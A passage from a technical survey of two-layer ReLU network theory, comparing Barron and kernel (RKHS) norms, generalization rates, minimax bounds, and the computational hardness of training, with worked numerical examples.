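p(v) = ε(e^(2u(v)) − e^(−2u(v))).

If ε is large, u only has to be small, and p(v) is close to 4εu(v). This is a combination of the functions σ(v·zᵢ), as is the density in the RKHS solution. If ε is tiny, u has to be large, and the exponential concentrates the mass where |u| is largest. If training fits the data, the final masses minimize the sum over neurons of q log(q/ε) − q among all exact fits. As ε goes to zero, the term q log(1/ε) dominates, so the fit approaches the one with the smallest total variation.

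The approach is slow as ε shrinks because it depends on log(1/ε). If u differs by 10% between two directions and the larger mass ends at 1, the smaller mass ends at about 0.9 for large ε, 0.25 for ε = 10⁻⁶ and 0.01 for ε = 10⁻²⁰. In the three-point problem, shrinking the initial weights would move the fit from a smooth curve like the spline towards the straight lines.

This calculation fails when neurons can turn, because J then accumulates along each neuron's own path. Small initial weights still have an effect, since a neuron's turning speed does not depend on its mass and the neuron can change direction substantially before it has grown much. But there is no general theorem that the resulting fit has the smallest Barron norm.

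#### What the step size rules out

The analysis so far assumes infinitely small steps. In practice, gradient descent has a finite step size η and cannot settle where the loss curves too sharply. On a parabola with curvature h, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by |1 − ηh|, so the distance grows if h exceeds 2/η, which is 20 for a step size of 0.1. In experiments, the largest curvature often rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, then stays near that value. This is called the edge of stability.

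For a two-layer ReLU network, a limit on curvature implies a limit on the weights. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, study networks with squared loss, no penalty and largest curvature at most 2/η. Here w excludes the bias. From earlier work they take the bound

Σⱼ |aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖gⱼ ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + (R + 1)√(2 · loss),

where R bounds the length of the inputs and gⱼ is a weight that depends on how the neuron's kink divides the training data. For an exact fit, the right-hand side is 9.5 at a step size of 0.1 and 99.5 at 0.01. As the step size goes to zero, the bound becomes useless, so this effect is absent from gradient flow.

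Without the gⱼ, the left-hand side would be the path norm with free biases. To find gⱼ, we multiply three numbers for each side of the kink and keep the smaller product. The numbers are the squared share of the examples on that side, their average distance from the kink, and √(1 + ‖c‖²), where c is their average position. If a kink separates one example from 99 others, the squared share on the smaller side is 1/10,000, compared with 1/4 if the kink splits the data in half. The step size therefore strongly limits neurons that bend the function in the middle of the data, but hardly limits those that bend it around a single example.

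This difference can be large when the data lie on the unit sphere. Consider n examples with labels ±1, any two of them at least 0.1 radians apart. A hyperplane can separate each example from all the others, so we can fit each one with its own neuron. That neuron's kink is at most 0.005 away from the example, so it needs |a|‖w‖ of at least 200 to produce an output of size 1. For 100 examples, the path norm is then at least 20,000. But the weight g is at most 0.005 × √2/10,000 for each neuron, and the weighted sum is only about 0.014 when each kink is as far from its example as possible. Liang and colleagues prove that networks can fit training data on the sphere exactly and still satisfy the curvature condition.

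The bound is more useful in a region surrounded by data, such as the set of points where every hyperplane through the point leaves at least a fraction T of the examples on each side. Any neuron with a kink in this region has a weight g above some positive minimum, so dividing the bound by that minimum gives a bound on the ordinary path norm of those neurons. All other neurons are linear in the region. The step size therefore controls a Barron-type norm in the interior of the data, though the control weakens towards the edge.

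This bound holds for every stable network, and many different networks satisfy it, so it does not imply that gradient descent finds the one with the smallest weighted norm.

### Training as kernel learning

The Barron norm is the smallest RKHS norm over all distributions π of neuron directions. We can therefore view mean-field training as a search for a good kernel, where the first layer determines π and training the second layer solves a kernel problem for the current π.

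*Mean-field Analysis on Two-layer Neural Networks from a Kernel Perspective* (Takakura and Suzuki, 2024) makes this exact by letting the output weights move infinitely faster than the input weights. At every moment, the output weights a(w) then minimize the loss plus a multiple of ∫ a² dπ, which is the squared RKHS norm for the kernel of π. The resulting objective depends only on π and is convex in π, even though the optimal output weights depend on π in a complicated way. The convexity follows from replacing a with the signed measure μ = aπ. The penalty ∫ a² dπ is jointly convex in μ and π, the loss is convex in μ, and minimizing a jointly convex function over μ leaves a convex function of π.

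The derivative of the objective with respect to π contains the term −a(w)²/2, up to constants, so neurons move towards places where their output weight would be larger in absolute value. If nothing else acted on them, they could stop at a global minimum only if |a| were equal for all of them and no larger anywhere else. Equal |a| is also the condition under which π attains the Barron norm.

Weight decay pulls the input weights towards zero, and random noise spreads them out. Adding Gaussian noise to each gradient step gives mean-field Langevin dynamics. In the limit, the noise adds λ times the negative entropy of π to the objective, where λ is the temperature. This term penalizes concentrated distributions. Mei and colleagues proved that noisy training with an L2 penalty converges in a number of steps that does not depend on the width.

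With noise, we no longer need to assume convergence. Takakura and Suzuki prove that the distribution converges exponentially fast to the unique minimizer, and that finite width and step size add an error of order 1/m + η that does not grow with time. Their neurons are smooth and bounded, such as tanh, so the result does not cover the ReLU. The guaranteed speed also drops sharply at low temperature. If the labels have size at most 1 and both penalty coefficients are 1 before being multiplied by λ, the speed contains the factor e^(−2/λ²), which is 0.14 for λ = 1 and about 10⁻⁸⁷ for λ = 0.1.

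Because of the entropy term, the limit is not exactly a Barron solution. Its natural function space allows only distributions π whose relative entropy to a fixed Gaussian is bounded. This space lies between the RKHS of the Gaussian and the full Barron space, and it can be much closer to the Barron space than you might expect from the entropy bound. The earlier example of the 30-degree cap in 21-dimensional space shows this, with the uniform distribution as the reference. The function built from that cap had an RKHS norm of about 2,290, but concentrating π on the cap gives a relative entropy of log(1/share), which is only about 16. For the 10-degree cap, the RKHS norm was 95 million and the relative entropy is about 37.

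Takakura and Suzuki also measure how well the learned kernel's similarities match those of the target, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For a target that depends on a single projection of the input, the match starts at order 1/√d, where d is the input dimension, and rises to a constant that does not shrink as d grows. Label noise counteracts this by giving the kernel more effective degrees of freedom than are needed for the target. They propose adding further random noise to the labels during training, and prove that this reduces the degrees of freedom.

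In *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026) study where neurons end up when the inputs are Gaussian, the target depends on a few hidden directions, and neuron directions are confined to a sphere. After long training, the density of neurons is proportional to e^(−V/λ), where V is the rate at which the loss changes as we add the neuron. If V differs by 0.05 between two neurons, their densities differ by about 5% at λ = 1 and by a factor of about 150 at λ = 0.01. Shang and colleagues prove that at low temperature (small λ) the neurons gather in separate clusters around the hidden directions, even though the entropy term penalizes clustering. The neurons change sharply from spread out to clustered at a temperature of about 1.

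For a target with one hidden direction v, the neurons gather either around v or around both v and −v, depending on a parity property of the target. For instance, if the target is an even function of the projection onto v, then v and −v fit the data equally well, so training can recover the direction only up to its sign.

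## How much data does each norm save?

Suppose we choose, from all functions of Barron norm at most D, one that fits n training examples as well as possible. The fit is misleading if some function in this ball can match the training outputs by luck and then do badly on new inputs. Rademacher complexity measures how much room a class of functions leaves for such luck. We attach a random sign ξᵢ = ±1 to each input and ask how closely the best function in the class can follow the signs:

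complexity = E[ sup over f of (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

If the loss has slope at most G, the largest amount by which true error exceeds training error, over all functions in the class, is on average at most 2G times the complexity of the class.

For the Barron ball, we write f as an integral over neurons and swap the sum with the integral:

(1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ f(xᵢ) = ∫ c(v) dμ(v), where c(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ σ(v·zᵢ).

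For a measure of total variation D, this integral is at most D times the largest value of |c(v)|, and it can reach that value when all the mass is on one direction where |c(v)| is largest. A single neuron can therefore follow the signs as well as an infinitely wide network of the same norm, so the bound does not depend on the width.

It remains to bound |c(v)| for the best neuron. The ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so a standard contraction lemma lets us replace σ(v·zᵢ) by v·zᵢ, at the price of a factor of 2 for the absolute value. The largest value of v·(1/n)Σξᵢzᵢ over unit vectors v is the length of (1/n)Σξᵢzᵢ. Because the signs are independent, the cross terms in its squared length average to zero and leave (1/n²)Σ‖zᵢ‖², which is at most 2/n for inputs in the unit ball. Hence

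complexity of the Barron ball ≤ 2√2 · D/√n.

With G = 1 and D = 10, about 320,000 examples keep the excess error below 0.1. With D = 1, 3,200 are enough. E and colleagues prove the corresponding bound on the unit cube, 2D√(2 ln(2d)/n), where the norm uses the sum of the absolute values of the input weights. Increasing the number of inputs, d, from 20 to 1,000 raises that bound by only 44%.

The RKHS ball is easier to handle. By the reproducing property, its complexity is D times the average norm of (1/n)Σξᵢk(xᵢ, ·), and the mean square of that norm is (1/n²)Σk(xᵢ, xᵢ). Since k(x, x) = ‖z‖²/(2(d + 1)), we get

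complexity of the RKHS ball ≤ D/√((d + 1)n).

For d = 20, this bound is 13 times smaller than the bound for a Barron ball of the same radius. Comparing a target's two norms directly therefore overstates how much data the kernel needs. The right comparison is between 2√2‖f‖_B and ‖f‖_H/√(d + 1). For the linear function v·z, whose norms are at most 2 and 2√(d + 1), these quantities are at most about 5.7 and 2, so the bounds show no disadvantage for the kernel. For the neuron spread over a 30-degree cap in the earlier example, they are about 2.8 and 500, using the norms over all of R^d. By these bounds, the kernel needs about 31,000 times as many examples.

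### Targets outside the ball

Many targets have infinite norm, and then we have to choose D. A larger ball contains a better approximation to the target but also more functions that could fit the data by chance. Bach works out the best compromise for several kinds of target.

Take a bounded Lipschitz function of d variables. Ignoring logarithms, a function of norm D can approximate it to within D^(−2/(d+1)), so the total error is of order

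D^(−2/(d+1)) + D/√n.

The two terms are equal at D = n^((d+1)/(2(d+3))), and both are then n^(−1/(d+3)). If the target depends on only s projections of the input, the approximation error is D^(−2/(s+1)), because the Barron norm of a function of s projections does not grow with d. The same calculation then gives n^(−1/(s+3)) for both terms.

| Target | Excess risk, without logarithms | Factor in n to halve it |
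|---|---|---|
| Affine function | √d · n^(−1/2) | 4 |
| Sum of k neurons | k√d · n^(−1/2) | 4 |
| Sum of k Lipschitz ridge functions | k√d · n^(−1/4) | 16 |
| Lipschitz function of s projections | √d · n^(−1/(s+3)) | 32 for s = 2 |
| Any Lipschitz function | n^(−1/(d+3)) | 8.4 million for d = 20 |

The factor √d appears because Bach bounds each coordinate of the input, so the input's length can grow like √d. If the ridge functions in the third row are smooth enough to have finite Barron norm, their rate is n^(−1/2) instead.

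In every row, the learner minimizes the training error over a Barron ball. This requires no knowledge of the projections, or even that they exist. Only the best D differs between rows, and in practice we could choose it by testing several values on held-out data. If we also measure input weights by the sum of their absolute values, and the projections involve only a few coordinates, the bound depends on d only through a power of log d. The number of input coordinates can then be far larger than the number of examples.

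No method can avoid the large data requirement in the last row. The lower bound for Lipschitz functions quoted at the start corresponds to a rate of n^(−1/d), and even at that rate, halving the error in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as much data.

For the kernel, Bach obtains n^(−1/(d+3)) even when the target depends on only one projection. The improved rates relied on measures concentrated on the relevant directions, which have no density relative to τ, so the same argument does not work for the kernel. Bach's kernel rate is only an upper bound on the error, so we need a lower bound to show that kernels do worse.

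### What no kernel can beat

Kernel regression predicts k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹y, where λ is the strength of the penalty. The prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, and the inputs alone fix the weights. Statisticians call any such procedure a linear method. Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, compare the best linear method with the best method of any kind. The inputs are uniform in the unit ball, the labels have Gaussian noise, and the target has bounded variation norm, with biases and an affine part free. For the worst such target, the mean squared error is of order

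n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)) for the best method, up to logarithms, and at least n^(−3/(d+3)) for any linear method.

We can see where both exponents come from using results in the section on neurons. Suppose a linear method uses combinations of m fixed functions. The Kolmogorov width implies that some target is at a squared distance of order m^(−3/d) from every such combination. Estimating the m coefficients from n noisy labels adds an error of order m/n. The total error is smallest when m is of order n^(d/(d+3)), which gives an error of order n^(−3/(d+3)). Parhi and Nowak use ridgelets, which are wavelets applied to one projection of the input, to prove the lower bound for linear methods in general.

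Covering the Barron ball with 2^m smaller balls requires a radius ε of order m^(−(d+3)/(2d)), so it takes about m bits to specify a function to accuracy ε. From n noisy examples we get about nε² bits for telling apart functions at distance ε. Setting m = nε² and solving for ε² gives the squared error of the best method, which is of order n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)).

| d | Best method | Factor in n to cut squared error tenfold | Linear methods | Factor in n to cut squared error tenfold |
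|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−0.80) | 18 | n^(−0.75) | 22 |
| 3 | n^(−0.67) | 32 | n^(−0.50) | 100 |
| 20 | n^(−0.53) | 74 | n^(−0.13) | 46 million |
| 100 | n^(−0.51) | 94 | n^(−0.03) | 2 × 10³⁴ |

Least squares over a ball of the variation norm attains the best rate. Training with weight decay also attains it, if training reaches a global minimum and the penalty has the right strength.

In one dimension the gap is small, and Parhi and Nowak point out that locally adaptive splines and wavelet shrinkage also reach the networks' rate of n^(−4/5). Their one-dimensional example oscillates quickly in some places and slowly in others. A cubic smoothing spline, which is a kernel method, uses one penalty strength for the whole interval. A strong penalty flattened the fast oscillations, and a weak one let the spline fit the noise in the slow parts. The minimum-norm ReLU network fitted both parts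 well. Their two-dimensional example was a triangular wave along a random direction. The ReLU network recovered it well, while a thin-plate spline, another kernel method, fitted it poorly. They tuned the penalties by hand and judged the fits by eye, so the experiments illustrate the theorem but don't measure the gap.

### How large are the constants?

These rates hide constants that depend on d in an unspecified way. If the constants grew exponentially, a good exponent would be little help. Liu, Dadi and Cevher (2024), in *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks*, prove a bound with an explicit dependence on d. For d ≥ 5 and a target of Barron norm at most R, a global minimizer of the squared loss plus a small path-norm penalty has squared error of order

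R²/m + R²d² · n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)),

apart from terms for the penalty and for occasional very large labels. The width matters only through the first term, so about √n neurons make that term no larger than the second. The dependence on d is polynomial, which rules out a hidden curse of dimensionality in this bound.

But the faster exponent helps very little in high dimension. For d = 20 it improves on n^(−1/2) by a factor of n^(1/42), while the bound also carries a factor of d² = 400. Ignoring logarithms and other constants, n would have to exceed 400⁴², or about 10¹⁰⁹, before this bound became smaller than the one from the single-neuron argument. For any realistic sample size, the useful guarantee for the Barron norm is still the simple one of order 1/√n.

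Liu, Dadi and Cevher also compared path-norm fits with tangent-kernel regression on two small problems, using a convex solver to find exact global minima. When the target was a single neuron in three dimensions, the two methods' errors fell at about the same rate, which the authors attribute to the low dimension. On a breast-cancer dataset with 30 inputs and between 40 and 300 training examples, the path-norm fit had a much lower test error, but the solver was slow and unstable.

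Functions with a finite spectral Barron norm are slightly easier to learn. In *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, Ma and Yang (2026) find the best possible rate for every order of that norm. The order-2 norm bounds the Barron norm, and its rate is n^(−(d+4)/(2d+4)) up to logarithms. In 20 dimensions the exponent is 0.545, compared with 0.535 for the Barron ball. ReLU networks whose depth grows like (log n)² attain the rate.

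### Kernels in high dimension learn polynomials

The lower bound for linear methods concerns the worst target in a ball. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) describes what kernels learn for any target when the inputs are spread uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere. It studies kernels that don't change when we rotate all the inputs together, which include the frozen-feature kernel and the tangent kernel. Let n be the number of examples and d the input dimension. If n lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), and not too close to either, these kernels can fit at most a polynomial of degree ℓ, and kernel ridge regression does fit one. With 100 input dimensions and 100,000 examples, the fit is therefore roughly quadratic.

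A rotation-invariant kernel has the same eigenvalue for every spherical harmonic of a given degree, so it cannot give more weight to the few harmonics that make up the target. In 100 dimensions there are 171,600 independent harmonics of degree 3, and a method using such a kernel has to estimate all their coefficients, even if the target is a cubic function of a single projection.

One test case is a single neuron σ(w·x), with the inputs scaled to length √d so that w·x is close to a standard Gaussian when d is large. Expanding the neuron in Hermite polynomials shows that the best linear fit leaves 27% of its variance unexplained, the best quadratic fit 3.3% and the best quartic fit 1.4%. (The cubic term is zero.) A kernel method trained on somewhat more than d² examples thus predicts the neuron quite well. But reducing the unexplained variance from 3.3% to 1.4% requires about d⁴ examples instead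 of about d², or 10,000 times as many for d = 100. Under the Barron bound, which falls like 1/√n, the same improvement requires about six times as many examples.

How much this matters depends on the accuracy we need and the size of the neuron. Multiplying the neuron's input weights by 10 multiplies the squared error of the best polynomial fit of any given degree by 100. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) notes that low-degree polynomials cannot express even one ReLU neuron with large enough weights.

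Ghorbani and colleagues find a similar stepwise pattern when data are unlimited and width is the constraint. With between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) neurons, random features fit a polynomial of degree ℓ and the linearized network fits one of degree ℓ + 1. The extra degree comes from having about d trainable weights per neuron instead of one. When data are the constraint, with between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) samples, both kernels fit only degree ℓ.

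### Two relevant coordinates out of many

Classification gives a setting in which theory and experiment address the same comparison. Chizat and Bach consider data whose two classes stay apart after projection onto r dimensions. Let Δ be the distance between the classes after the best such projection, and R the largest length of an input. They bound the error of the max-margin classifier in three steps:

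1. Some Lipschitz function of the r projections equals +1 on one class and −1 on the other. Its slope is 2/Δ.
2. A function with Barron norm of order (R/Δ)^((r+3)/2) approximates it to within 1/2, and so still classifies every example correctly. (We scale the inputs to the unit ball here.)
3. Dividing by that norm gives a function of norm 1 whose margin is of order (Δ/R)^((r+3)/2).

The max-margin classifier has at least this margin. If the margin is γ, the single-neuron bound limits the share of new inputs it misclassifies to about 1/(γ√n), which is

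(R/Δ)^((r+3)/2) / √n,

up to constants that depend on r, an arbitrarily small increase in the exponent and some smaller terms. For the Barron norm we may use any r. For the RKHS norm, Chizat and Bach prove the bound only with r = d.

In their experiment, the inputs fall into nine disks on a 3 × 3 grid in the two relevant coordinates, and each disk receives a random label. Every other coordinate is uniform noise between −1/2 and 1/2. They trained either both layers or only the output layer of ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons. They varied n with d = 15, then d with n = 256, and averaged the test error over 20 runs. Training both layers gave the lower test error.

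The error still depended on d when both layers were trained. This agrees with the theorem, since R grows like √d as we add noise coordinates. The disks are 1/8 apart, so with r = 2 the bound grows like d^(5/4). With r = d, the bound grows faster than exponentially.

But the theorem cannot explain the size of the errors. At d = 15 and n = 256, R/Δ is about 15.5, and even with r = 2 the bound is about 59 before constants, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Chizat and Bach also note that n^(−1/2) is not the best rate for separated classes, where the test error can fall exponentially with n. The experiment supports the predicted advantage of training both layers, and the bound gives a plausible reason for it.

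### When a fixed kernel is enough

The advantage of the Barron norm disappears if the target is smooth enough. The classical minimax rate for functions with k square-integrable derivatives is n^(−2k/(2k+d)). Functions in the RKHS have k = (d + 3)/2 such derivatives, and substituting this gives

n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)),

which is exactly the best rate for the Barron ball. A kernel can therefore learn a function from the RKHS ball as fast as any method can learn one from the Barron ball. What the Barron norm adds is a larger set of targets that we can learn at that rate. In Parhi and Nowak's experiments, the thin-plate spline and the ReLU network both did well on a sum of three Gaussian bumps in two dimensions.

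Kernels also do well if the inputs concentrate along the directions that matter. Suppose all the inputs lie in an s-dimensional subspace. The arc-cosine kernel depends only on the lengths of z and z′ and the angle between them, so on these inputs it equals the kernel for s-dimensional data times the constant (s + 1)/(d + 1). A constant factor doesn't change the interpolant, and with a penalty we can absorb it into the penalty's strength. The kernel therefore learns exactly as it would in s dimensions, without adapting to the subspace. Ghorbani and co-authors made this point more generally in 2020, for inputs that vary more along the relevant directions than along the others. In Chizat and Bach's experiment the noise coordinates had the same range as the relevant ones, which is unfavourable to a kernel. Shrinking the noise coordinates towards zero would bring the kernel's problem closer to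 the two-dimensional one.

### Kernels that learn directions

If the relevant directions are unknown, a kernel method can estimate them. A Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) fits a kernel model, uses it to estimate which input directions affect the output most, stretches the inputs along those directions and fits again. Each step is still a kernel method, but the kernel now depends on the labels, so the lower bound for linear methods no longer applies.

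*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera et al., 2026) compares RFMs with two-layer networks on clustered data. Each cluster c has its own centre μ_c and direction v_c, and within the cluster the output depends only on v_c·x. With one or two clusters, the RFM did about as well as the networks, and both did much better than a fixed Laplace kernel. An adaptive kernel can therefore recover most of what a network gains from learning features when the target has a single set of relevant directions. As the number of clusters grew, the RFM's lead over the fixed kernel shrank, while the networks stayed ahead of both.

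Bach's rates suggest why. A neuron whose input weights combine μ_c and v_c can respond to v_c·x within cluster c and stay at zero elsewhere, so with K well-separated clusters the target is roughly a sum of K functions, each depending on two projections of x. For such sums of Lipschitz functions, Bach's bound for the Barron norm is of order K√d · n^(−1/5), whose exponent doesn't depend on K. An RFM applies one linear map to all inputs, so at best it can isolate the space spanned by all the centres and directions, which has up to 2K dimensions. With 25 clusters, that space can have 50 dimensions, and treating the target as a general Lipschitz function on it gives a rate of n^(−1/53) instead of n^(−1/5). These rates are upper bounds for exact minimizers, so they don't prove the result. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that networks can approach the optimal error with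 a number of examples polynomial in K and that methods based on one global low-dimensional representation cannot.

The trained networks contained neurons of the kind this explanation requires. In one test with 25 clusters in 60 dimensions, the ReLU networks had about 3,900 active neurons. About 16% of them had input weights almost entirely in the plane spanned by a single cluster's centre and direction, compared with none after the researchers randomized the weights' directions. About two-thirds of these specialized neurons got more than half of their total squared activation from their own cluster.

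Abedsoltan and colleagues also fitted a separate RFM to each cluster, using the true cluster labels, which the networks never received. These local RFMs continued to outperform the networks. So the global RFM fell behind because it used the same linear map for every cluster, not because it used a kernel.

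## Can training find a function of small Barron norm in reasonable time?

The sample bounds for the Barron norm assume a learner that finds the best function in a Barron ball of radius D. Finding that function is a convex problem in the measure μ, but μ has infinitely many coordinates, one for each neuron direction, so convexity alone doesn't guarantee a fast algorithm.

### Adding one neuron at a time

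The Frank-Wolfe method, or conditional gradient method, builds the measure one neuron at a time. Let f be the current network and gᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) its residual on example i. For squared loss, each step does two things:

1. Find the direction v that maximizes |(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢσ(v·zᵢ)|. This is the neuron whose outputs correlate best with the residuals.
2. Replace f by (1 − ρ)f ± ρDσ(v·z), where the sign is that of the correlation. At step t, counting from zero, ρ = 2/(t + 2).

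One neuron is enough in step 1, as in the complexity bound, because the correlation is linear in μ. The new f is an average of two functions in the ball, so it stays in the ball. After t steps, f has at most t neurons.

Bach gives an error of order 1/t after t steps of this method. For inputs in the unit ball, half the mean squared training error exceeds the best possible value by at most 16D²/(t + 2). With D = 1, about 1,600 steps bring the excess below 0.01, whatever the input dimension. All the difficulty is therefore in step 1, which requires maximizing a function with many local maxima over a sphere in R^(d+1).

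For threshold neurons, which output 1 if v·z > 0 and 0 otherwise, step 1 means finding the linear classifier with the smallest weighted error. Guruswami and Raghavendra proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish data that some linear classifier classifies almost perfectly from data on which every linear classifier does little better than guessing. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can come within a constant factor of the best neuron on every dataset. Bach extends this conclusion to the ReLU through a reduction by Livni and co-authors.

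### The distance between two zonotopes

For the ReLU, Bach also gives step 1 a geometric meaning. Let P be the zonotope formed by adding the segments from 0 to gᵢzᵢ over the examples with positive residuals, and N the one formed from the segments from 0 to |gᵢ|zᵢ over the examples with negative residuals. To go as far as possible in direction v within P, we take the far end of each segment with v·zᵢ > 0 and the origin for the others. The distance reached is the sum of gᵢσ(v·zᵢ) over the positive residuals. Therefore

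Σᵢ gᵢσ(v·zᵢ) = (extent of P in direction v) − (extent of N in direction v).

The maximum over unit vectors v is the largest distance from a point of P to the set N. If the new neuron may have either sign, we also compute the largest distance from a point of N to the set P, and take the larger of the two. This larger value is the Hausdorff distance between the zonotopes P and N.

For example, suppose there is no bias and the residuals are +1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and −1 at (1, 1). Then P is the unit square and N is its diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). No point of P is farther from the diagonal than the corner (1, 0), which is 1/√2 away, so a best neuron has the weight vector (1, −1)/√2, which points from the diagonal towards that corner. This neuron outputs 1/√2 at (1, 0) and zero at the other two points. Since N lies inside P, no neuron has a negative correlation with these residuals.

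The geometry doesn't make the problem easier in high dimension. A neuron with positive output weight can lower the loss only if P is not contained in N, and even deciding whether this holds is NP-hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that this question is equivalent to whether a two-layer ReLU network ever outputs a positive number. In our case the network is Σᵢ gᵢσ(v·zᵢ), with input v and the data zᵢ as weights.

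Bach looked for a convex relaxation, an easier problem whose solution is nearly as good. A solver that always comes within a factor κ of the best correlation would be useful, because a modified Frank-Wolfe method then does at least as well as the best function of norm D/κ. Even κ = √d would be acceptable, since we could increase the norm bound D by a factor of √d and use about d times as much data. Ellipsoids approximate zonotopes to within a factor of about √d, but step 1 needs the difference between two zonotopes. That difference can be tiny compared with either zonotope, and then the approximation errors are much larger than the difference itself. The relaxations Bach found run in polynomial time, but their guarantees need a number of examples exponential in d. Bach left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm could avoid this.

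### What later work settled

If d is small, exact training is possible. The n examples divide the sphere of directions into regions, and within a region every neuron is active on the same examples. The combined contribution of a region's neurons with the same output sign to the training outputs is therefore linear in a single vector. Pilanci and Ergen used this in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (2020) to turn training with weight decay into a finite convex problem. The penalty is the sum of the lengths of these vectors, so the solution minimizes the loss plus a multiple of the Barron norm. But there are about (n/d)^d regions, which is around 6 × 10¹⁴ for 300 examples in 10 dimensions.

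In the worst case, the exponent in the running time probably has to grow with d. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that deciding whether one zonotope extends outside another is W[1]-hard in the dimension. Under a standard assumption, this rules out running times in which d affects only a constant factor and not the exponent of the input size.

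Training can be easier on random data. In *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, Kim and Pilanci (2024) keep only a random sample of the regions. For Gaussian inputs, with n/d fixed and d large, they prove that the resulting training objective is at most C√(log 2n) times the optimum, for some constant C ≥ 1. This bound can be weak. For n = 1,000 the factor is at least 2.75, so if the optimum is 40% of the zero function's objective, the bound doesn't rule out returning the zero function.

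Under a cryptographic assumption, the answer to Bach's question is no for learning, as opposed to fitting the training data. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, consider Gaussian inputs and labels with a small amount of Gaussian noise. They prove that if a polynomial-time algorithm could predict even slightly better than a constant for every network with somewhat more than √(d log d) neurons, there would also be a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest vector in a lattice. Cryptographers assume that no such quantum algorithm exists for general lattices.

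The hard targets are zigzags along one hidden direction w. Their slope alternates between about 2√d and −2√d, with about 4√d kinks per unit of w·x, so the total change in slope is about 16d per unit. Nearly all Gaussian inputs have |w·x| at most of order √(log d), so a Barron norm of order d log d, counting the biases, is enough to represent a target on those inputs. Since this norm is polynomial in d, the lattice assumption implies that no algorithm can learn every function of finite Barron norm using time and data polynomial in d, the norm and the inverse of the error.

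This proof requires noise. Li and colleagues leave open the case of exponentially small noise, where fragile lattice-based methods can already learn a single cosine neuron.

### Parity is cheap but slow to learn

Parity gives a simpler example of the gap between norm and training time. Take inputs with d coordinates, each ±1, and let the target be the product of k of them. If s is the sum of those k coordinates, the product alternates between +1 and −1 as s runs through −k, −k + 2, …, k. For k = 3 we can write it as

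x₁x₂x₃ = −1 + σ(s + 3) − 2σ(s + 1) + 2σ(s − 1).

In general we need a constant, one neuron for the first slope and k − 1 neurons for the turns, or k + 1 in all. The neuron σ(s − b) has k input weights of 1 and a bias of −b, so its length is √(k + b²). Each turn changes the slope by 2. Hence

‖f‖_B ≤ 1 + √(k + k²) + Σ 2√(k + b²),

where b runs over −k + 2, −k + 4, …, k − 2. For large k the sum is close to ∫|b| db from −k to k, which is k². The bound is about 12.5 for k = 3 and 115 for k = 10, and d does not appear in it.

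To find the k coordinates, training has to tell the target apart from every other parity of k coordinates. A statistical query asks for the average of some function of x and y, and the answer may be off by up to a tolerance τ. As *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions* (2024) notes, computing a gradient is a special case. For uniformly random inputs, the lower bound takes three steps:

1. Since y is ±1, every query has the form g₀(x) + g₁(x)y. Only the average of g₁(x)y depends on the target.
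2. Different parities are uncorrelated and have mean square 1. If g₁ has mean square at most 1, its squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² of them exceed τ in absolute value.
3. For every other parity, zero is an acceptable answer. A query that returns zero therefore rules out at most 1/τ² candidates.

With d = 1,000 and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ candidates. At a tolerance of 0.001, roughly the accuracy of an average over a million examples, training needs at least 2.6 × 10¹⁷ queries. Each gradient step on a network with 10,000 neurons computes about 10 million derivatives, so training would take about 26 billion steps. For fixed k and τ, the number of queries grows like d^k. If k grows like log d, the norm bound grows only like (log d)², while d^k grows faster than any polynomial in d.

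Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, describe how width and data trade off here. The derivative with respect to the weight on xᵢ contains a factor xᵢ, which cancels one coordinate of the parity if xᵢ is among the k, so the network only has to detect the remaining k − 1. For first layers that start with non-negative weights, they find that

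(number of fresh examples) × (number of effectively different neurons)

must be of order d^(k−1), up to logarithms. For k = 3 and d = 1,000, ignoring constants, that could be 1,000 neurons and 1,000 examples, or 10 neurons and 100,000 examples. A few neurons are enough to represent the parity once its coordinates are known. The result treats sampling error as a worst-case error and assumes that a gradient of exactly zero leaves the first layer unchanged.

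These limits don't apply to every algorithm. Without label noise, each parity example gives a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves the system in polynomial time. Barzilai (2026) points out in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* that specially designed networks can simulate this, and that the link between statistical queries and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is only heuristic. Still, with gradients of realistic precision, parity rules out any bound on training time that is polynomial in both d and the Barron norm, which is why the convergence theorems for mean-field training give no useful general rate.

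*Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (2020) proves a similar limit for inputs that are Gaussian rather than Boolean, with noiseless labels from a two-layer network.

#### Single-index and multi-index targets

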